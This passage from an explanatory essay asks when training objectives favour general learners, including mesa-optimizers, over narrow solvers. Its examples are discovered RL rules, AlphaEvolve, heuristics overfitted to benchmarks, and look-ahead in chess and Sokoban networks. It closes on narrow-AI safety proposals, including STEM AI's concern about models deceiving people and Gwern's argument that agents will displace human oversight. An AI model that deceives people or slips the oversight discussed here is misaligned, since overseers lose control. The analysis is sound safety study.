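| **LunarLander** | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| **Breakout** | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| **Space Invaders** | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| **Qbert** | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| **Seaquest** | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103's training environments did not include Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, or LunarLander. Disco103 did far better on both than an untrained rule, but worse than DQN. The other four environments are Atari games from its training set, although Gaspard's agents saw the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen. With small networks and short training, these tests were well outside the conditions in which Disco103 was discovered, and scores varied a lot between agents. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Disco103 performs at full scale, but they show that a rule discovered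 from 103 environments can still do worse than a much older handwritten one on a simple control task.

Disco103 also adapts through a memory of its own, which it carries from one update to the next as it changes the agent's weights. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied this memory with Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which leaves the best strategy unchanged but can upset an update rule. With its memory intact, Disco103 scored at least 80% of the way from random to ideal play for every multiplier tested from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, Disco103 reached that level only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

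However, comparisons of how fast rules adapt are sensitive to the experimental setup. When Luo reversed the agent's controls partway through Catch, Disco103 appeared to recover much faster than DQN. But both methods relearn from a store of past experience, and the stores differed in size. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo also emptied the stores at the moment of the switch.

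### Which environments to train on

Jackson and colleagues examined the number of training environments separately from their kind. They used Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a forerunner of DiscoRL that Oh, Hessel and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). Jackson's team trained LPG on small grid worlds, in which an agent walks around walls to collect objects. They then tested the discovered rule by using it to train new agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

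When Jackson and colleagues drew the levels at random, using more levels gave better results on MinAtar. Every set came from the same distribution, so the improvement came from the number of levels rather than their kind. But five hand-designed levels, made to emphasize chance events and the problem of working out which action earned a reward, gave better results than 64 random ones. Most random levels are too simple to be of much use for training. For example, a maze that requires much exploration rarely appears by chance.

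The researchers then looked for a way to pick informative levels automatically. A designer who simply chose the levels with the lowest scores would keep choosing impossible ones. Jackson and colleagues instead train a second agent on each level with a standard handwritten algorithm A, and measure

$$\text{algorithmic regret} = V_{\phi}(A) - V_{\phi}(\eta)$$

which is how far the learned rule falls short of the handwritten one. On an impossible level both agents score nothing, so the regret is zero. It is also zero on a level that both master. It is high where the handwritten algorithm learns something that the discovered rule does not, so the level is known to be learnable.

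Levels with high regret led to better results on MinAtar than the same number of random levels at every set size the researchers tried. The gap narrowed for larger sets, partly because these included levels with lower regret. The researchers also tried measuring regret against a perfect policy, which should be more exact, but this worked less well. They suspect that it favours artificially hard levels, because a perfect policy needs no time to learn.

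The full method, GROOVE, keeps choosing high-regret levels as the rule improves. After training only on grid worlds, GROOVE's rule scored higher than LPG's on 39 Atari games and lower on 17, with one tie. On new grid worlds, LPG fell below 75% of the handwritten algorithm's score on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did. The two were about equal on the easier half of the levels, so the choice of training levels mainly helped on the harder ones. Both rules still did worse on Atari than the best handwritten algorithms. Even so, training on simple grid worlds produced a rule that could also train agents to play video games.

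Gaspard instead discovered its rule on 16 artificial games. Random neural networks determine how each game responds to actions and gives rewards, so the supply of games is in principle unlimited. The discovered rule did better than an untrained rule on all 26 games tested. It covered 96% of the distance between random play and DQN on four new games from the same generator, but scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. The artificial games reward the agent at every step and end after 128 steps, so they may contain few problems that require long-term planning. According to Gaspard, too little variety or too little training could explain the shortfall. Its only discovery run used less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, and Gaspard did not compare repeated practice on a few games with a constant supply of new ones.

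Goldie and colleagues made a comparison of that kind one level up, by improving an AI agent that designs algorithms. Researchers had earlier trained neural networks to replace single parts of a learning algorithm, such as the optimiser, which turns errors into changes of weights. In this experiment, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the part as code, and a second language model revised the first one's instructions after seeing its results. The second model always made 30 revisions, based on one task repeated 30 times, 30 different tasks, or something in between. The table shows Elo ratings, as in chess, for the resulting algorithms on datasets the agent had not seen.

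| Different tasks used | Rating in familiar domains | Rating in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 965 | 983 |
| **5** | 978 | 994 |
| **10** | 991 | 1,000 |
| **30** | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Under the usual Elo formula, the agent tuned on 30 tasks would beat the one tuned on a single task 64% of the time in familiar domains and 56% in new ones. The 56% figure is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two ratings overlap. Instructions tuned on many tasks also contained broader advice about machine learning than those tuned on few, which mostly covered details of those tasks.

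### One size or every size

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, runs the results and retains those with high scores. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Most of these problems ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of *n* shapes. They ran the system in two modes.

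In *search mode*, the goal is to find a good construction for one size, say *n* = 11. AlphaEvolve writes search programs, each of which has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Generating a program with a language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the program can then check millions of candidates with little compute. Successful runs often use several specialised programs in sequence, with early ones making large improvements and later ones refining the details.

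When programs are tested on a single size, the useful ones search for the best construction. A program that printed that construction would also score well, but nobody knows it at the start. Once a program finds it, the mathematicians can keep the construction and discard the programs.

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve must write one program that works for any *n*, and the score covers many values. Georgiev and colleagues call this mode more challenging, but it did produce general constructions. One concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In ordinary space such a set is infinite, so the researchers used a finite version, a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is prime and lines that leave one side re-enter on the other. The aim is to use as few points as possible. They scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the grid, over many large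 primes. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$$

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. That makes 53 of the 125 points when *p* is 5, and 697 of 2,197 when *p* is 13. It slightly improves the best previous bound.

The scores alone could not establish this formula, because they covered only a finite sample of primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system, derived a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into a form that a computer can check. A proof covers the whole class, a guarantee that the designer of a delivery planner can rarely get. The arguments in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked those proofs by hand.

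A simpler case is the puzzle of stacking *n* identical blocks so that the top one reaches as far as possible over the edge of a table. The greatest overhang, in block lengths, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which first exceeds 1 at four blocks, so that the top block lies entirely beyond the edge. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a scoring function that did not mention blocks, and it had the right form of solution after one or two rounds. The answer is well known, though, so the language model may have recognised the puzzle.

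Programs scored over many sizes sometimes still treated some sizes specially. When the researchers asked for a published construction of a related kind of set, AlphaEvolve reproduced it and then improved on it slightly with tricks that happened to work for small primes. They also found that showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small *n* helped it find programs that worked for a wide range of *n*. They used this approach for the blocks, the Kakeya sets and a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's optimal arrangement for an Olympiad problem of that year among its results.

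The two modes are hard to compare directly, because the researchers usually chose the one that suited the problem. Still, scoring on every size produced formulas that do no searching, while scoring on one size produced programs that mostly search. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues would suggest the reverse, because in that model each type of instance needs its own policy, whereas one pattern covers every stack of blocks.

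### Heuristics that fit their tests

Outside pure mathematics there is seldom a formula to find, and program-writing systems more often produce heuristics, or rules of thumb. One popular test is online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time. The solver must put each item into a bin before seeing the next, while using as few bins as possible. A human-designed rule called Best-Fit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

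Papers on FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, and on a similar system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), reported rules that beat Best-Fit. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) points out that those tests used few instances, with item sizes from the same distribution as in training. The study compares five of the machine-designed rules with five handwritten ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, mainly by the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

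| Rule | Item sizes during design | Overall rank out of 10 | Results by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-Fit** | Handwritten | 1 | First or equal first on 10 of 12 |
| **FunSearch, first rule** | Uniform | 2 | No outright win, but close to Best-Fit on most |
| **EoH project, code-only rule** | Weibull | 4 | First on the Weibull dataset |
| **FunSearch, second rule** | Uniform | 8 | Outright first on one |
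| **FunSearch, third rule** | Weibull | 10 | Last on all 12 |

A Weibull distribution is a skewed curve that resembles the item sizes in many practical problems. The third FunSearch rule was trained on Weibull instances but came last even on the Weibull dataset, which had different parameters, so it had specialised in something narrower than Weibull distributions in general. The code of the first FunSearch rule shows how a design can depend on its test. The rule scores a bin by comparing the space left over with ten fixed thresholds, nearly all at 20 units or less. Capacities in the benchmark run from 50 units to 1.5 million. In the largest bins, almost every gap exceeds the thresholds, so the rule gives nearly all of these bins the same score.

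Goldie and colleagues saw similar signs with three language models from 2025. Two rated lower against the standard algorithms on unseen datasets than on the datasets they had used for design, while the third rated higher. Failed programs often contained details such as the exact dimensions of the data the agent had tested them on.

One response is to look for the cases where a heuristic fails. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that shows the language model such instances, explains why the heuristic does badly on them, and designs specialised strategies for different regions of the input space. The resulting heuristics performed about 28 times better than FunSearch's in the worst case, and their average performance improved too. *RAISE* (2026) automates the search for bad cases, but limits how far they may depart from the expected distribution. This limit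 keeps the designer from sacrificing ordinary performance to handle very unlikely cases, but it also keeps the search from reaching kinds of instance far from those it started with.

Other researchers accept specialisation and produce several heuristics. *EoH-S* (2025) argues that the single heuristic with the best average performance often fails on instances of a different size or distribution. It proposes a small set of complementary heuristics, so that at least one suits each instance. According to *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization using LLMs* (2026), related methods group instances by their features or by which heuristics do well on them. The resulting sets are portfolios, like SATzilla. The designer produced them in response to a greater variety of instances, without making any individual heuristic more general.

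### General without learning

Best-Fit works on almost any list of items, and the block-stacking formula is right for a tower of any height. Neither improves with experience. In the terms of Kirsch and colleagues, they show zero-shot generalisation, which is all these problems require. The block-stacking program is given *n* and needs nothing else. An agent that starts a new video game, by contrast, isn't told how the game responds or what earns a reward, so it has to find out by playing. DiscoRL's environments differ in ways the agent must discover, whereas *n* fully specifies the block puzzle. This is why a broad test can favour a learning rule in the first case and a fixed formula in the second.

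The researchers' choice of what to design also matters. DiscoRL can only produce update rules, so the breadth of its objective affected how widely its product worked but was not why the product could learn. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program-writing system with a similar restriction. It may change only an agent's learning logic, while the network and optimiser stay fixed. Every working candidate in that search is a learning rule, whether the designer scores it on one environment or many.

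## What fixed and tightly specified objectives still reward

Suppose the courier company makes its test as narrow as it can. It scores planners on past orders from one city, prints every road closure on the order list and wipes the planner's memory after each plan. The score includes every cost the company cares about, and the company accepts only small programs that answer within a second. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such restrictions might make mesa-optimizers less likely. One way to apply them would be to build many separate AI services instead of one general system. The suggestion follows from their toy model, in which variety favours optimisation at run time, but a tight specification restricts more than variety.

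### Five restrictions

| Restriction | For the delivery planner | What becomes less useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed distribution** | Test mornings and working mornings come from the same city, with the same probabilities | Coping with new conditions |
| **Fully stated input** | The order list shows every closed road | Learning hidden facts |
| **Short lifetime** | The company wipes the planner's memory after each plan | Experimenting for later benefit |
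| **Complete scoring rule** | The score counts fuel, wages, lateness and everything else that matters to the company | Guessing at aims that the score leaves out |
| **Limits on size and run-time computation** | The program has one megabyte of memory and one second per plan | Storing a lot of knowledge, or searching for long |

The case for tight specification is strongest in tic-tac-toe, which Hubinger and colleagues cite as a task that simple rules solve perfectly. Each of the nine squares is blank or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. Four bits can encode a move, so a table of the best moves needs less than 10 kilobytes. A program that played through every possible game before its first move would have to follow up to 362,880 orders of play, and would choose no better a move than the table gives.

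Flexibility that a task never uses can also cause errors. Suppose a planner watches for unannounced closures in a city that announces all of them. If it wrongly infers a closure on one morning in a hundred, and each detour adds 20 minutes, it wastes an average of 12 seconds a morning. In the bandit experiments, too, networks with short lifetimes did best if they never explored.

An objective can favour general solvers, favour narrow ones, or be indifferent. Let J be the score, including any charge for size or computation, and compare the best general solver that the designer could build with the best narrow one:

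$$\Delta = \max_{\text{general}} J - \max_{\text{narrow}} J$$

The objective rewards generality if Δ is positive and penalises it if Δ is negative. If Δ is zero, it does neither, and which solver the designer produces depends on factors outside the score, such as the designer's habits or how much work each design takes. In tic-tac-toe, Δ is zero when the objective ignores computation, because the table and the exhaustive search both play perfectly. Any penalty for computation makes Δ negative.

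### Chess with the search done in advance

Like tic-tac-toe, chess has fixed rules, a visible board and an agreed result, but it has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, far too many to store in a table. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, examines how well a network can play without a separate program to explore future moves.

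The researchers, nearly all at Google DeepMind, collected 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in every position by searching through possible continuations. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel computing. The researchers then trained transformers to reproduce these estimates. During a game, a trained transformer estimates the value of each legal move, and a few lines of code pick the move with the highest value.

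The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: people resign lost games that programs play to the end, ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The next table gives ratings from a separate tournament between programs.

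| Player | Searches outside the network | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer, 9 million parameters** | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| **Transformer, 270 million parameters** | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| **Leela Chess Zero, policy network alone** | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| **Leela Chess Zero with tree search** | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| **Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move** | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

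Under the usual Elo formula, the largest transformer would score about 9% against the version of Stockfish it learned from. Doubling the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 Elo points, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a still larger network would close the gap.

Memorisation cannot explain this strength, since only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the designer still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched each training position in advance. In Millidge's terms, the network is an amortised optimiser. Ruoss and colleagues point out that this method needs a strong source of answers from the start and is unlikely to do much better than it. A designer can therefore use this method to remove search from a chess player only if a good searcher already exists.

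Even this chess task was not fully specified. The network received the current board but not the earlier ones, so it could not tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which leads to a draw. The training labels also gave every forced win a value of 100%, regardless of how many moves it took. In winning positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The researchers added a check for repetitions, and when all of the network's top five moves looked almost certain to win, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The player that earned these ratings therefore still relied on Stockfish's search in some winning positions. Scoring faster wins higher might have made this unnecessary.

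Later networks have also played well without external search. Ruoss and colleagues report that chess-specific adaptations let the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) returns to the original method, with Stockfish 17 as the source of answers.

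### Look-ahead inside a chess network

"Without search" means only that no program outside the network explores future moves. The network might still do something similar internally. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of look-ahead in a policy network from Leela. The network has 15 layers and proposes a move in a single pass. It learned from games that an earlier network played using tree search. It keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has computed about each one.

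The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal values for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook arrives there only on the third move.

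To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the original puzzle but replaced the internal values for one square with those from the changed puzzle. In layer 10, replacing the values for the third move's destination reduced the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Of the other squares, leaving out the one they had changed and the first move's destination, the most influential reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

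They also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million, that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing it lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's destination from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

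These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead along the best line of play in hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position.

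In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves along largely parallel internal pathways. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 29% and another move 36%. They traced the error to too much weight on defensive considerations around one pawn.

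Look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests still found look-ahead in the network on these puzzles. Late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and when the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network therefore seems to combine look-ahead with learned preferences for certain kinds of move. None of these studies shows that it scores lines of play against an internally represented objective, so it's unclear whether it is a mesa-optimizer.

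The chess objective appears to reward look-ahead, at least in hard positions. Limiting run-time computation might remove look-ahead, but it would probably also make the network play much worse. Sandmann and colleagues measured a rating of 1082 when the network had to choose a move after 11 of its 15 layers, 1670 after 14 layers and 2268 after all 15. These ratings exaggerate the loss in playing strength, because a smaller network trained from the start could organise its computation differently. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. A two-layer network solved 55% of the chess puzzles and a 16-layer network solved 81%, though a four-layer network did worse than either.

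A short lifetime would not remove the need to look ahead. Ruoss and colleagues scored their network on one position at a time, but each label depended on what might happen many moves later. By Richens and colleagues' result on immediate goals, a player might need no world model if the objective counted only pieces captured on the current move. However, that player would fall into simple traps. The designer could instead restrict the game, for example to endings with seven pieces or fewer. Programmers have built complete tables for these endings, but the tables are no help in the opening.

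### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Nothing happens by chance, and the whole grid is visible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play using only rewards, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network repeats its internal computation several times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, and it solved considerably more of the harder ones when it had extra time before its first move.

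This suggested planning, but complicated rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked inside such a network. The hypothesis was that the network would record, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Simple classifiers predicted both directions far more accurately from the network's memory than from the board. The directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid.

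The researchers then made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the routes became more accurate. In their examples, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. These routes appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

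The strongest evidence comes from changing the network's plans. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 where the player could push a box along a short or a long path. They then altered the network's memory to record the long path. When they did this in the deepest layer, the player took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time in the first set, and pushed the box along the long path 80.6% of the time in the second. Random changes of similar size succeeded 28% and 4% of the time.

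*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Some of the network's connections encode how each push moves a box, and they extend a route one square at a time. When a route reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. This is a form of backtracking, and it is closer to run-time search than anything the chess studies found.

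The Sokoban network's planning is still narrow. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), it solved zigzag levels on grids up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones. A fixed, fully stated task can therefore reward a procedure that plans at run time but works only for that task, on levels up to a certain size.

Guez and colleagues' results give some idea of how much limiting repeated computation would lower performance. Their network with repeated computation failed on 1% of new levels, while a large ResNet and an ordinary convolutional network, which both lack it, failed on 4% and 8%. However, Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet too, so banning repetition would lower performance without reliably preventing planning.

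### What a text does not state

The basic training objective of a language model seems tightly specified, because the designer scores the model on a fixed collection of text by the probability it gives to each next word. But a text rarely states everything about its writer that affects the next word, such as what the writer knows or wants. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model of people could be a very good starting point for predicting training data that people produced. They add that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including internal motives.

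Much simpler hidden facts can also reward learning. Suppose the company trains a predictor on its drivers' old notebooks. Each driver has a private code for "left with a neighbour", equally likely to be any of 1,000 codes, and writes it 50 times. A predictor given only the current note loses log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, each time the code comes up, which adds up to about 500 bits per notebook. If the predictor is also given the earlier notes, it loses about 10 bits on the first use and almost nothing after that.

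The objective therefore rewards learning during use, even though the notebooks never change. But it doesn't determine how general that learning must be. A predictor could compare the first code with a stored list of 1,000 possibilities, or copy whatever code it found earlier in the notebook. Both methods score the same on the old notebooks, but only copying works for a new driver who invents a new code. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, how quickly each method developed helped determine which one a network learned.

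The company could remove this reward by stating the hidden fact. If every note carried the driver's name, a predictor could store each driver's code and have no loss even on the code's first use. This would work for a known list of drivers, but no one could label a large body of text with everything that influenced its writers. The company could instead shorten the predictor's lifetime by showing it one note at a time, but the predictor's loss per notebook would then rise from 10 bits to 500.

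The experiments with coin tosses and regression don't show how much of a large language model's ability to learn from its prompt comes from hidden facts about writers, because nobody can list those facts for a real collection of text.

### A short program for one maze

A general solver can have an advantage even when there is only one instance and nothing about it is hidden. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a task in which a program receives a map of a maze and must output a path through it. The maze is always the same, so the program could store the path. But if the maze is long and complicated, the list of turns may be longer than a procedure that finds a path through any maze. A designer that prefers short programs might then choose the general procedure.

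Suppose the path through a maze passes 5,000 forks, each with two exits, and the turns follow no pattern. Storing the path takes 5,000 bits. A general maze solver might take 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of code, however big the maze is. If the designer scores programs that solve the maze by length alone, the general solver scores better because it is 3,000 bits shorter. If length doesn't count, the two programs score the same, and the objective neither rewards nor penalises generality.

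A charge for computation can reverse the result. Suppose the general solver takes a million steps to find the path, while the other program needs 5,000 steps to read it out. If each step costs as much as λ bits of length, the general solver is better as long as

$$2{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,\lambda < 5{,}000 + 5{,}000\,\lambda, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda < 0.003$$

With a higher penalty on running time, the designer stores the path, so the program is two and a half times as long as the general solver and someone has to solve the maze beforehand. Strict limits on size and time could exclude both programs. For example, with a maximum of 3,000 bits and 100,000 steps, the stored path is too long and the general solver is too slow.

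The general solver's advantage also depends on its receiving the map. Without a map or feedback about the walls, a program would have to contain a map to search, and that map would take up more space than the path. A fully stated input therefore has opposite effects in the two examples, removing the reason to learn a driver's code but making a short general maze solver possible.

Few designers select for short programs directly. Hubinger and colleagues describe how training can still favour simple solutions indirectly, through penalties on a network's weights, the tendency of networks to fit simple functions, and limited capacity. A small network has to get as much performance as it can from few parameters, which may favour a compact general method over a long list of answers. Vendrov's objection that gradient descent has no particular reason to prefer short programs also applies here. The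 maze argument is stronger for a designer that writes source code, because a short general procedure is often easier to write than a long list of turns.

### Starting from a general model

Suppose the company wants a program that sorts complaints into five folders. It could train a small model for this job alone, or it could *fine-tune* a general language model, which means training it further on examples of the job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers usually make specialised models by fine-tuning general ones. The general model may also be able to answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, but this doesn't raise its score on a test of sorting complaints. If both models sort equally well, they score the same on the objective, and the company will choose the cheaper one.

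Suppose fine-tuning a general model costs $1,000 and building a specialist costs $50,000, but the general model costs one cent more per complaint to run. The general model is then cheaper in total for up to 4.9 million complaints. A company that handles more than that has a reason to use a narrow model even if nobody restricts its choice.

A designer may sometimes have to train broadly to get a narrow skill at all. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task in which a network reads 64 random bits and must report whether the number of ones among 16 of them is odd or even, without being told which 16. Of 40 networks trained on this task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. The researchers then added four easier tasks, each using a different four of the 16 bits, and a signal showing which task to do. With these additions, 27 of the 40 networks learned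 the hard task, typically within 200 million examples. One explanation is that these networks first learned the four easy answers and then combined them.

The benefit came from the breadth of the training data, which made a good solver easier for gradient descent to find. A network that could do only the hard task would have scored just as well on it. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and note that developers can train self-driving cars without a large body of text. It is unclear how often the effect matters in practice.

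A designer might also train broadly and then remove the skills that the job doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of such tasks. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family's hardest task, then trained the network a little more on that task. The network could often still recover some of its skill at the other family's hardest task, because the two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied between training runs. A penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero separated the skills better, and in the network they illustrate, deletion then removed the unwanted skill completely. In less extensive tests on handwritten digits and language models, they tentatively found that pruning produced better small models than training from scratch or training a small model to imitate a large one.

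These results suggest that unneeded skills can survive further training on a narrow task, at least in small networks. They do not show how much of a large model's general ability survives ordinary fine-tuning, or whether training it on one job changes how it does other jobs.

A fixed distribution does not discourage the reuse of a general model, because a test of sorting complaints does not measure the model's other abilities. A strict size limit would exclude most general models, but the company would then need a small model that does the job well. Training on the job alone may not produce one, as happened with the 40 failed networks. The company could also deduct points for unneeded abilities, but this would penalise only the abilities it thought to test.

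## Limiting breadth as a restriction on AI design systems

A company can restrict the jobs it gives AI systems instead of penalising abilities they don't need. Several AI safety proposals take this approach. Their proponents hope that systems confined to narrow jobs could do most of what people want from a general system, while giving designers less reason to produce one.

### Proposals for narrow work

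Hubinger and colleagues call their version *task restriction*. They suggest that many separate services might together offer everything a general system could, so developers who accepted the restriction might still be able to compete.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI services that each do a bounded job for a client, with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design aircraft, and others might build, test and upgrade services. Together they could eventually cover any task that people want done, including AI research, although no single system could do everything.

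In this scheme, development is separate from use, so a translation program does not need to be able to develop AI. Its developers can pool experience from many copies, as the makers of self-driving cars do with millions of miles of driving a day. They can also test each version thoroughly before release, because it will not change afterwards. Drexler thinks that discussions of AI often confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert, and an AI product could likewise be very capable without learning anything during use.

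Drexler also disputes the common assumption that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. A race car optimised for speed cannot carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, if the objective penalises computation, stronger optimisation should remove abilities that the job does not use. Developers who want a narrower product can set the penalty above the actual cost of computing. The argument does not hold without a penalty, because the objective then gives no reason to remove unused abilities.

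The 2020 proposal *STEM AI* restricts the subject matter instead. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. A model that knew nothing about people would be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger and colleagues give a related reason to avoid tasks that involve people, who often act as optimisers. A system that can reason about optimisers could probably use the same mechanisms to optimise. Solving some purely technical problems, such as protein folding, would be valuable enough to justify building a STEM-only system. But such a system could not help with research on making AI systems serve human aims, since that requires thinking about people.

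STEM AI limits what a model considers, but an AI designer limited in this way could still create another model that considers much more. Suppose an AI system knows graph theory and statistics but nothing about people, and writes a route planner that learns from drivers' reports. In use, the planner might learn that some drivers report a road as closed whenever they dislike it. It would then have a crude model of people, which its designer lacked. Developers could try to prevent the system from producing any optimisers, or to ensure that every optimiser it produces is *myopic*, meaning it optimises only its immediate output. Either way, they would have to check the products as well as the designer.

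### The demand for systems that adapt

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restrictions like these will not survive competition. A *tool AI* only supplies information, such as a suggested route, and a person decides whether to use it. An *agent AI* acts by itself. Gwern says people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get directions. Human oversight also slows the system down. If the overseer takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

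Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and decide how long to compute will learn more efficiently. An agent can also decline to act, so it should always be able to match a tool. Gwern says this last step holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from exploring. A planner that the company replaces every few weeks may not have enough time, like the short-lived planners in the back-road example.

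Many of the essay's examples concern choices during design, such as which images to train on or how many layers a network should have. A designer can make these choices and still deliver a product that doesn't make such choices itself. This part of the argument therefore supports building agent-like designers more strongly than building agent-like products.

In response to the economic argument, Drexler argues that competition affects some decisions more than others. Where reaction time matters, as in markets and on battlefields, competition will push organisations to hand tactical control to AI systems. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, so people have less reason to give them up and can evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. A general agent may also add little if design services can produce whatever new service a client needs. However, Drexler accepts that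 the same services would make such agents easier to build. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, observes that AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, still endorses much of it but reads the report as suggesting that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. The report neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many jobs. Drexler's later *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applies the report's idea to language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Services that all use the same general model can still divide up the work, but they may be narrow only in what the company asks them to do.

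### Two specifications for a delivery planner

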